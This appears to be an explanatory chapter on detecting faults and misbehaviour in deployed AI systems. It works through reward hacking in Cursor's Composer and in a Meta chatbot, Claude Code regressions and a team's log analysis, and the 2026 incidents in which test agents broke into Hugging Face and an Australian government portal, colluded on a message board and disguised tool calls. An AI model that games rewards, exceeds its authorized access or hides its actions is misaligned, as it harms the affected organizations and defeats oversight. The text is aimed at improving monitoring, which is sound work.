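Composer's broken calls and evasive questions are examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher reward without doing what its developer wanted. A model that cheats in a simulation "simply posts a higher score", but Jackson and colleagues argue that real-time training makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get something done and each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

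Programmers notice when their code doesn't work, which gives Cursor a check that a simulation lacks. But Cursor's two cases offer only limited support for this argument. Users who received broken tool calls were presumably annoyed, but Cursor discarded those examples before they could affect the reward. And Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring with revealing the decline in editing.

Monitoring can also expose cheating in simulated training, which involves no real users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes practice tasks in which the company deleted a feature from a program and asked the model to rebuild it. In one task, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct part of an outside library. Cursor found these workarounds with monitoring agents.

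Jackson and colleagues also make their argument conditional on a reward that "truly captures what users want". An experiment at Meta shows what can happen when the reward does not. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a heart from users. About 1 in 1,000 messages did. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, each with a different weight on this prediction, and compared them in an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

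| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart when a conversation ends pleasantly, and messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye even when the user had not finished, and in one conversation it did so turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

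The users in this test were real, but their hearts did not expose the reward hacking, because the metric rose most for the version with the most obvious hack. Han and colleagues noticed the problem by reading responses and then counted how often a word appeared, much as OpenAI did with goblins.

The goodbyes can explain only a small part of the 28% increase in hearts. Even if a "bye" doubled a message's chance of getting a heart, its appearance in an additional 2.1% of messages would raise hearts by only about 2%. Most of the increase probably came from the chatbot's more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues found both by reading responses and with a sentiment classifier. Whether cheerfulness is a fault depends on what the user wanted, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

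Before the researchers used the reward model in training, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in A/B tests across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Nobody had trained those versions to raise this score. A strong correlation among such models doesn't guarantee that a model trained for the score will be good in other ways, as OpenAI had found after it used thumbs-up data as a reward in April 2025.

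Cursor's argument is therefore stronger for code, which a programmer can run, than for conversation. Even in coding, people may keep an edit with a security flaw they haven't noticed. A reward based on kept edits would then favor flaws that users are slow to discover.

Combining several signals helps, because a hack that raises one often lowers another. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, using Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In simulated conversations, rewarding longer user messages led users to ruminate and show more distress. Rewarding agreement and other signs of a good relationship raised the retention predicted by a model and reduced signs of distress. But users also wrote shorter messages, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that they were disclosing less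 rather than feeling better. As with Composer's broken calls, the distress measure improved because evidence of failure was missing.

A combination of 26 signals raised predicted retention without a significant change in distress, and a version of Ash trained on it improved actual retention in a live A/B test. But a model can still hack a combination of signals if the training is aggressive enough. When the researchers trained an open model on the same combination with a more aggressive method, its replies grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much substance.

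Operators therefore need some measures that they do not train on, which are hard to preserve. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how Cursor watches for new behaviors during training and sometimes adds a reward to correct them, as it did after the model began writing long chains of reasoning into code comments. Each added reward trains the model on something Cursor had previously only monitored. After Cursor changed the reward to stabilize editing, a steady editing rate was weaker evidence that the edits were useful, because the model could also keep the rate up with trivial edits. Cursor tests separately for the opposite error by asking the model questions that call for an answer and checking whether it edits code anyway.

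### Slower feedback from longer tasks

Composer's interactions are mostly short, so Cursor usually receives feedback within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer in the background, with users returning only every few hours or less often. They expect this to make feedback less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished result rather than a single edit.

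That could remove some opportunities for reward hacking. An agent that avoids a hard step by asking an unnecessary question may score well on that step, but the task will still be unfinished when the user returns. With a five-hour cycle, however, feedback that arrives eight hours after the work would be about a version Cursor had already replaced at least once.

Later feedback is also harder to trace to a particular action. In the simulated conversations with Ash, Zhu and colleagues found that predictions of whether a user would return barely distinguished one candidate reply from another. The typical difference was 0.010, compared with 0.140 for the combination of signals. Cursor describes the same problem in long coding runs, where one call to a nonexistent tool among hundreds of valid calls has little effect on the final reward. When training Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint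 at the point of the mistake, such as a list of available tools, and trained the model to act as it would have with the hint.

The problem affects monitoring as well as training. If a faulty tool call lowers the chance that a long task succeeds from 70% to 69%, an operator who tracked only whether tasks succeeded would need about 34,000 tasks from each version to detect the difference. Counting the faulty calls directly would take far fewer tasks, as with the language-switching bug in Codex.

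## Three overlapping faults in Claude Code

Operators may first learn of a fault from annoyed users if it barely changes how often long tasks succeed. This happened to Anthropic in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, the coding agent it had launched a year earlier. Claude Code runs from a programmer's command line and can read files, edit them and run programs. The software around its language model, often called a harness, controls the model's standing instructions, how much of the earlier conversation it receives and how long it reasons. Three changes to the harness made Claude Code worse for different people at different times.

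### What Anthropic changed

In February, Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model in Claude Code with the reasoning effort set to high. Models usually give better answers when they reason for longer, but this one sometimes took so long that the program seemed to freeze. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium, which in its own tests had made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7.

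In the meantime, it had added notices showing people how to raise the effort, but most stayed on medium. People tend to leave defaults alone, and someone who doesn't know why the answers got worse has little reason to look for a setting, so users would look satisfied on a chart of their settings even if they weren't.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made its earlier edits. To avoid reprocessing a long conversation at every turn, Anthropic stores a processed copy in a cache, which it deletes after a period of inactivity. In the next change, on March 26, Anthropic began removing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, since it would have to reprocess those anyway. The software was supposed to do this once, when the user came back, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session,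 so Claude kept only its latest block of reasoning. Claude continued working but forgot things, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and, because the model tended to be wordy, added an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. The instruction made the model worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

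### Why it looked like a general decline

The table shows what three kinds of user would have experienced. A long break means leaving a session idle for more than an hour before resuming it.

| Period | Default effort, no long breaks | Default effort, long breaks | High effort, long breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Less reasoning | Less reasoning | Normal |
| March 26–April 6 | Less reasoning | Less reasoning and lost memory | Lost memory |
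| April 7–9 | Normal | Lost memory | Lost memory |
| April 10–15 | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| April 16–19 | Length limit | Length limit | Length limit |

On April 8, the first user would have said the problem was over, while the third would have said it had started two weeks earlier and was still happening. An engineer who restored high effort on April 7 and waited for complaints to stop would have seen some continue because of the caching bug, and might have concluded that effort had never been the problem.

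An overall average would not have helped much. Suppose the caching bug affected 5% of sessions and raised their failure rate from 20% to 30%. The failure rate for all sessions would rise only to 20.5%. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting that rise would take about 102,000 sessions each from before and after the bug appeared. Among resumed sessions, about 260 from each period would be enough, but an analyst would have to think of separating sessions by idle time.

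The caching bug also caused cache misses, which are easier to count than instances of worse code. Each time the software removed reasoning, the conversation no longer matched the stored copy, so Anthropic had to process more of it afresh. The company believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. At prices quoted in one user's analysis, a million tokens cost $1.50 to read from the cache and $15 to process afresh, so a turn in a conversation of 100,000 tokens could cost up to $1.50 instead of $0.15. A chart of cache misses in resumed sessions might have exposed the bug even if nobody had noticed worse code.

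### Why Anthropic's checks missed the faults

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but could not at first distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, so complaints would probably have risen even if nothing had gone wrong.

Neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems at first. Many employees used a version for testing new features rather than the one customers had. Two unrelated changes also made the caching bug harder to reproduce. One was an internal-only experiment with message queues. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the public version.

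The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. To catch it, a test needed to resume a session after a real or simulated hour's break and then check several later turns. Even after engineers knew there was a problem, they took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. OpenAI had diagnosed ChatGPT's flattery within days, but it had only one recent update to suspect.

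Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes again. Given all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. This is promising, but Anthropic already knew these changes contained a bug. A fairer trial would mix them with bug-free changes and also count false alarms.

Specific examples from users helped Anthropic most in finding the faults. People who report problems are not a random sample, as Instagram's survey showed, but to reproduce a bug, an engineer needs one good example more than an accurate estimate of how often it occurs.

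### Finding a 3% drop

Anthropic had tested the length limit for several weeks and seen no decline in the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, it used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit.

A drop this small is easy to miss. If a model solves 70% of tasks and an instruction lowers that to 67%, the earlier formula shows that about 3,700 tasks are needed for each version of the prompt to detect the drop. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

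Testing many lines on many evaluations also produces some false alarms, as counting many words would. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the drop appeared in two models, though the models are related and were tested on the same evaluation.

Ablation can miss harmful lines that do the same thing. Suppose two instructions both tell the model to be brief, and either is enough to harm its coding. Removing one leaves the other in force, so each looks harmless. This could matter because Anthropic says the length limit caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. Comparing the entire new prompt with the old one would reveal the harm from such a pair.

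Anthropic has promised to run broad evaluations on every change to the prompt and to have more employees use the public version. It will also gradually roll out changes that might make the model less capable. If it chooses the first users at random, a gradual rollout also works as an A/B test.

### One team's logs

Claude Code saves a record of each session on the user's computer, so customers can analyze the records themselves. In a widely shared complaint on GitHub, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, wrote that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. She had analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Using the logs, Claude itself wrote a long version of the analysis, which benvanik (2026) posted as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. It has the same sample sizes and covers January 30 to April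 1.

| Measure | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–March 7 | March 8–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These process measures describe how the agent worked, not whether it succeeded. Someone who edits a file without reading it is more likely to break the surrounding code. The analysis gives examples, such as new code inserted between a function and the comment describing it.

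But the dates don't fit Anthropic's account well. More than four-fifths of the fall in reads per edit had happened by the middle period, nearly all of which came before the effort change of March 4. In the weekly figures, the ratio fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the next week. Laurenzo also dates the decline to February in the complaint quoted in PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. The ratio fell further in March, from about 3.0 in the last two weeks of February to about 1.9 in the four weeks from March 9. Lower effort could explain this later fall if the team had left the setting at its default.

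InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* finds that the reported symptoms "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes. The logs are too limited to support that claim, since they cover only the first week of the caching bug and end two weeks before the length limit.

According to the analysis, quality dropped because Claude reasoned less, and the drop coincided with a change in early March that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that this change affected only what users could see (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). He may be right about March, but the reasoning was still visible in late February, when, by the analysis's estimate, it was already 67% shorter than at the start of the month.

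Another candidate is adaptive thinking, a feature introduced with Opus 4.6 in early February that lets the model decide how much to reason at each turn. Cherny, who also suspected it, posted on the forum Hacker News as bcherny in reply to a user who had sent in five bad sessions. He said telemetry showed high effort on every request, so the lower default was not the cause. Claude had not reasoned at all on the turns where it made things up, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. This is a good lead, but Cherny would also need to know how often Claude skips reasoning and still answers correctly. Of the users who replied after switching the feature off, one saw a huge improvement and another got similarly poor results.

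Anthropic's final account does not list adaptive thinking as a cause. Willison (2026) took that account to mean that the models were not the cause. That is true of the three faults, but it does not explain the February decline.

The team's work may also have changed. In early March, it went from running one to three sessions at a time to running as many as ten or more, on more projects. The good period is a small baseline of about 1,200 edits, a total implied by its 72 edits to unread files being 6.2% of all its edits. The period from March 8 had about 15,000.

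Reads per edit can also fall even when nothing is wrong. An agent that reads a file once scores 1 if it makes one large edit and 0.1 if it makes ten small ones, even if the resulting code is the same. The share of edits to unread files is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how the agent divides its work.

The team wrote a script to catch Claude when it tried to stop early, asked for needless permission or blamed failures on older code. The script fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before. This is the most dramatic number in the analysis but also the weakest, because the team wrote the script in response to such incidents, so it may not have existed earlier. In the same logs, the number of times users corrected Claude for avoiding responsibility rose much less, from 6 before March 8 to 13 afterwards.

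Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that many users suspected Anthropic of deliberately making Claude worse to save computing power for Mythos, a larger model, which the company denied. The log analysis offers some apparent support for this suspicion, but it depends on two hours of the day with little data. After March 8, the estimated length of Claude's reasoning differed by a factor of 8.8 between the best and worst hours, compared with 2.6 before, which could mean that Anthropic was rationing reasoning at busy times. However, the best hour is based on 13 blocks of reasoning and the next best on 50, and without those two hours the factor is 2.6 again. The suspicion was reasonable, since lower effort does save computing power, but session logs don't show why a company changed a setting.

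*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security issues and completed tasks. This figure is harder still to interpret, but it doesn't contradict Anthropic's 3%, which describes one instruction's effect on one evaluation.

### What an interruption means

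By the last week of March, the AMD logs showed 11.4 interruptions per 1,000 tool calls, more than twelve times the original rate. The analysis counts each interruption as a mistake the user noticed. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, which covers millions of interactions from before the faults, shows why this assumption is often wrong.

New users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does between two messages from the user. More experienced users interrupted it in about 9%, yet they also seemed to trust it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Anthropic explains that users who approve each action in advance seldom need to interrupt, while those who let the agent work on its own interrupt when it goes wrong. Experienced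 users may also attempt harder tasks.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical and emphasizes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings fit the same numbers, because an increase from 5% to 9% is large in relative terms but leaves 91% of turns uninterrupted. A log can't show whether the user was watching during those turns.

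Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 19% the user already had enough help, wanted to do the next step personally or had changed the requirements. These interruptions don't necessarily mean that Claude had done anything wrong.

These proportions suggest how the effort change could have gone unnoticed in an interruption rate. Suppose there are normally 100 interruptions, with 32 for context or corrections and 17 for slowness. If lower effort raises the 32 by a quarter, to 40, and halves the 17, to 8.5, the total is 99.5. The interruption rate barely changes even though Claude makes more mistakes, because users interrupt less often for slowness.

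A changing mix of users can also hide a fault. Suppose new users interrupt 5% of turns and experienced users interrupt 9%. If each group supplies half the turns, the average is 7%. If the number of turns then doubles and all the additional ones come from new users, the average falls to 6%. A fault that made everyone interrupt a sixth more often would bring it back to 7%, and the chart would show no change. Comparing users with similar experience avoids this problem.

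A fall in interruptions is also hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's employees, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. This could mean that Claude had improved or that people had stopped checking. Claude's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which favors the first explanation, but Claude also judged whether the tasks succeeded.

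Approval rates are similarly ambiguous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to run a command or take another action. Nearly all of the requests may have been safe, or users may have approved them without reading. When Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command, 86% approved it. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, but the result still makes a high approval rate poor evidence of safety. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests that they read plans more carefully.

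In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic checking the default for new sessions on most of its plans. Users who accept the default see far fewer permission requests, so later approval and interruption rates cannot be compared with those in the February study.

### When a finished task is still a failure

A feed's log mainly records what the system displayed and how the user responded, while an agent's log also records the agent's actions in order. Before anyone knows whether the agent's edits work, an analyst can count how many were to files it hadn't read. The analyst can also start from a bad result and trace it back to a turn in which the agent didn't reason. The log may also include a direct check on the work, such as a test that passed or failed, whereas a user scrolling past a post provides no such check.

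Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses such evidence to measure success in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model judged from each transcript whether the user had achieved their goal. A stricter measure, verified success, also required hard evidence, such as passing tests or a saved change to the code that matched the request. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, 77% of sessions succeeded at least partly, but 15% were verified successes. For users with intermediate knowledge or more, the figures were 91–92% and 28–33%.

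The true success rate may lie anywhere in that wide gap. Some sessions succeed without leaving evidence because the user takes the answer and leaves. In others, the agent may have wrongly said it was done without the user or the judging model noticing. The stricter measure also depends on whether users say they got what they wanted. Managers had slightly more verified successes than software engineers, which Anthropic thinks may be partly because managers are more likely to tell Claude when it has succeeded.

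The same study counts errors, failed tests and repeated attempts as signs of trouble. But an agent that tests its work will record more failures than one that doesn't, and more retries as it fixes them. If a fault made Claude run fewer tests, its logs would show fewer failures and retries, much as Cursor's agent could score better by editing less. An operator should therefore count how many tests the agent runs as well as how many fail.

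Code that passes its tests may still be unacceptable. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have rejected many that passed the automated tests. Their reasons could include that the code didn't do its main job, broke something else or was of poor quality. Poor quality matters most to whoever modifies the code later, perhaps months after the session ended. Anthropic can't observe whether anyone uses the code from a session or throws it away.

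The measures work worst on unattended runs, where the interruption rate is zero however badly the agent performs. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ wrote that a drop in quality is obvious in interactive use but goes unnoticed in automated pipelines "until 3 tasks downstream". Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions left out automated use, which makes up a substantial share of activity.

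## Who noticed the agent break-ins of 2026

In mid-2026, AI agents being tested by companies and a government institute entered outside computer systems without permission. Because these were tests, no customer was there to interrupt an agent or complain later, so a warning had to come from the testers' own monitoring or from the organizations whose systems the agents entered. In the best-documented case, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, noticed an attack on its systems at least six days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover that its agents were responsible.

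### The record at OpenAI and Hugging Face

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, gives most of these dates.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging unapproved messages, and agents reaching the internet |
| June 27 | Staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
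| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal server and shut it down |
| July 8 | Agents in a new round of tests reach the internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
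| July 19 | An alert reveals suspicious activity inside OpenAI |
| July 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face again, and the companies connect the two investigations |

Counting from July 8, OpenAI took 11 days to detect the break-ins and one more to diagnose them. But its staff had seen agents on the internet 54 days before the July 19 alert, and on June 27 they had traced a warning to the right evaluation. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) emphasizes these missed chances. As with Facebook's ranking after April 2019, much of the delay was in acting on a signal. The agents' assignment was to exploit software flaws, so signs of an attack may have looked like the test working as intended.

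Even earlier, two OpenAI employees had told executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring new models during testing, according to a New York Times report quoted by Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to keep releases on schedule. The employees were warning about weak monitoring in general, so their emails don't count as detecting this fault.

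The July 19 alert flagged unusual account activity within OpenAI's own research systems, not the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days before. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation, so it might have identified OpenAI without being contacted.

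Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected the intrusion by using language models to sort through security telemetry and correlating the signals they picked out. But noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that, according to a later company timeline, several tools had produced signals, but the alerts were not given high enough priority during the attack. Both accounts can be true if the system connected the signals late. The attack began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face says a serious signal now pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

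OpenAI says the software it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI revised this monitoring after studying the incident and gives no false-alarm rate for it.

### Where the accounts differ

In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its "security team discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is true of the July 19 alert, but a reader could take it to mean that OpenAI had detected the attack on Hugging Face by itself. By the technical report's dates, OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, although Tom's Hardware's headline, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, suggests that OpenAI knew and kept quiet.

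It is also uncertain how long Hugging Face took to detect the intrusion. On Thursday, July 16, the company wrote that it had detected it "earlier this week", which suggests Monday, July 13. But Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. The attack ended on July 13, so detection would have been on July 11, the day the agents got in.

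Other differences matter less. OpenAI dates the activity from July 8, when its agents reached the internet, while Hugging Face's log starts early on July 9. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) cites a company talk for dating OpenAI's first contact to July 16 rather than July 17. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* refers to two agents, but OpenAI's report describes many agents running on each of two models.

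Outsiders have checked only part of this record. The evaluation group METR spent six days at OpenAI reading agents' transcripts, but its review did not cover how OpenAI handled the incident. The dates of the May and June warnings therefore come only from OpenAI, though the company had little reason to invent warnings it had failed to act on.

### Break-ins that surfaced later

Outside organizations can't be relied on to notice an agent's break-in. On June 18, an OpenAI agent entered a portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system*, the agent was researching public spending on medicines during an internal test. OpenAI discovered the break-in about eight weeks later, in mid-August, when the Hugging Face incident prompted it to review old runs.

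OpenAI then waited nearly four more weeks, until September 10, to tell the agency by emailing a public inbox. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that staff read the email the next day, alerted Australia's cybersecurity authorities on September 15 and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. OpenAI said it had waited because it wanted to finish investigating. It has since apologized (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026).

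Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models between July 30 and September 9, and discusses them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar incident, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report, says these incidents happened without the knowledge of Anthropic, Meta or Google. Their live monitoring evidently failed too, but this doesn't establish how long each company took to find out or what evidence revealed the incidents.

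The UK government's AI Security Institute identified 19 cases, all from July 25 to 28, in which agents exceeded the limits of its own tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Scientific American reports that the institute had no purpose-built system for watching the evaluation in real time.

Break-in rates in such tests are a poor guide to how often agents would break in as products. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that OpenAI had reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

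### Why averages hide severe events

An operator who averages over many runs counts a harmless mistake and a break-in equally. In OpenAI's review of one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant, while the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply. For example, if 100 of every 10,000 runs involve unauthorized communication and the number of serious cases among them rises from 1 to 20, the overall rate stays at 1%.

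A long clean record is also weak reassurance. If *n* independent runs produce no severe event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because at that rate an operator would see no severe events about 5% of the time. After 10,000 clean runs, the rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, or 300 events in a million runs.

Operators therefore need an alarm that is triggered by a single severe event rather than by a change in a rate. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the June 27 run.

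Aggregate data can still show operators which tasks to watch. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that had been solved. An operator could identify such tasks before a test and remove them or monitor them more closely.

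### Cooperating agents are not separate observations

The calculation for clean runs assumes that one agent's behavior doesn't affect another's. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that this was far from true in July. Of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests, about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. In a random sample of 30 agents' runs, 9 of the agents had received assignments that came directly or indirectly from the same agent. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%.

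Suppose a test has 1,000 agents, and each has a 0.1% chance of starting a break-in on its own. If the agents can't communicate, the operator should expect about one break-in, and five or more would be very unlikely. If they can communicate, and 700 join once any agent starts, there is a 37% chance that nobody starts (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and a 63% chance that hundreds of agents take part. An operator who saw no break-ins in one test might conclude that at most 0.3% of agents would ever misbehave, and then see 70% do so in the next test.

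The same problem affects comparisons between models. AISI found its 19 cases in 10 of 122 runs. One of those runs involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves nine for Anthropic's Mythos 5. That is 1 of 35 Sol runs (3%) and 9 of 43 Mythos runs (21%), a statistically significant difference if every run is independent. But AISI reports that the cases came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos agent, so the data are weak evidence of how often either model would do this again.

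Agents may also alter the evidence. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained tool calls that an agent had disguised, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately receive. The two findings may concern different records. Either way, process measures, such as how many files an agent reads before an edit, are safe to use only if the agent can't change the log.

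### Counting incidents from public posts

Public posts are another source of warning that doesn't depend on the companies. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, searched X for posts about AI systems that secretly pursued goals their users or developers did not want. The researchers collected only posts with a screenshot or a link to a conversation, screened them, scored the evidence on a nine-point scale, kept those that scored at least 5 and merged duplicates. They identified 698 incidents from 183,420 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026.

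Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing the subject rose only 1.7-fold. This difference is some evidence that attention alone does not explain the increase. But the comparison doesn't account for growth in use, such as the doubling of Claude Code's users in early 2026. People may also have become more willing to post screenshots, even if general discussion grew slowly.

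An invented example shows how a count can rise this much when agents behave no worse than before.

| | First month | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to agents | 10 million | 20 million |
| Incidents per 10,000 tasks | 1 | 1 |
| Actual incidents | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that users post with evidence | 2% | 5% |
| Incidents counted | 20 | 100 |

The count rises fivefold because use doubles and the share of incidents that people post rises 2.5-fold. The count could also fall while agents get worse, if people grow used to incidents or agents get better at hiding them. Dividing 698 by 183,420 doesn't give a prevalence, because the researchers searched for posts that already seemed to describe the problem.

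Later figures need the same caution. The Centre counted 306 incidents in July 2026, 94% more than in June, according to 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*. The Hugging Face attack became news that month, and comparing incidents posted before and after July 16 would help show how much of the rise came from publicity. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, and METR adds others as it finds them, so the total can only grow.

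These collections are better for discovering kinds of misbehavior than for measuring trends. To turn a count into a rate, researchers would need companies to publish how many tasks their agents perform. A regular perception survey, like Instagram's, would also help.

### What companies must report

Companies also have some legal duties to report incidents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

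- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm, such as to health or property

Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider even this range too slow for an emergency, when responders may need information within hours. Constantin also notes that the rules may not cover the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI used it only internally.

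California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, although the law separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Developers may therefore not have to report a break-in that injures nobody.

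Both sets of deadlines start only once the company knows about the incident, so they don't shorten the time it takes to detect one. They also don't require a company to tell the organization whose systems its agents entered. Even if they had covered the Australian case, OpenAI could have been unaware of the break-in for the eight weeks before mid-August without missing a deadline, and a report to European or Californian officials would not have prompted Services Australia to check its portal.

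## Monitoring when staff may not read conversations

The investigators of the 2026 break-ins could read the agents' transcripts because the agents were taking tests. Customers' conversations, by contrast, can contain medical histories, trade secrets and marital quarrels, and there are too many for people to read. Some companies therefore use software to process the conversations and show staff only summaries or counts. But most methods that hide one person's conversation also tend to hide rare behavior, which may be what the operator most needs to see.

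### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the tool that Anthropic built for this purpose. It processes a sample of conversations in five steps:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Anthropic instructs it to leave out names and other private details.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups similar conversations into clusters.
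3. The software drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads some of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description reveals private information.

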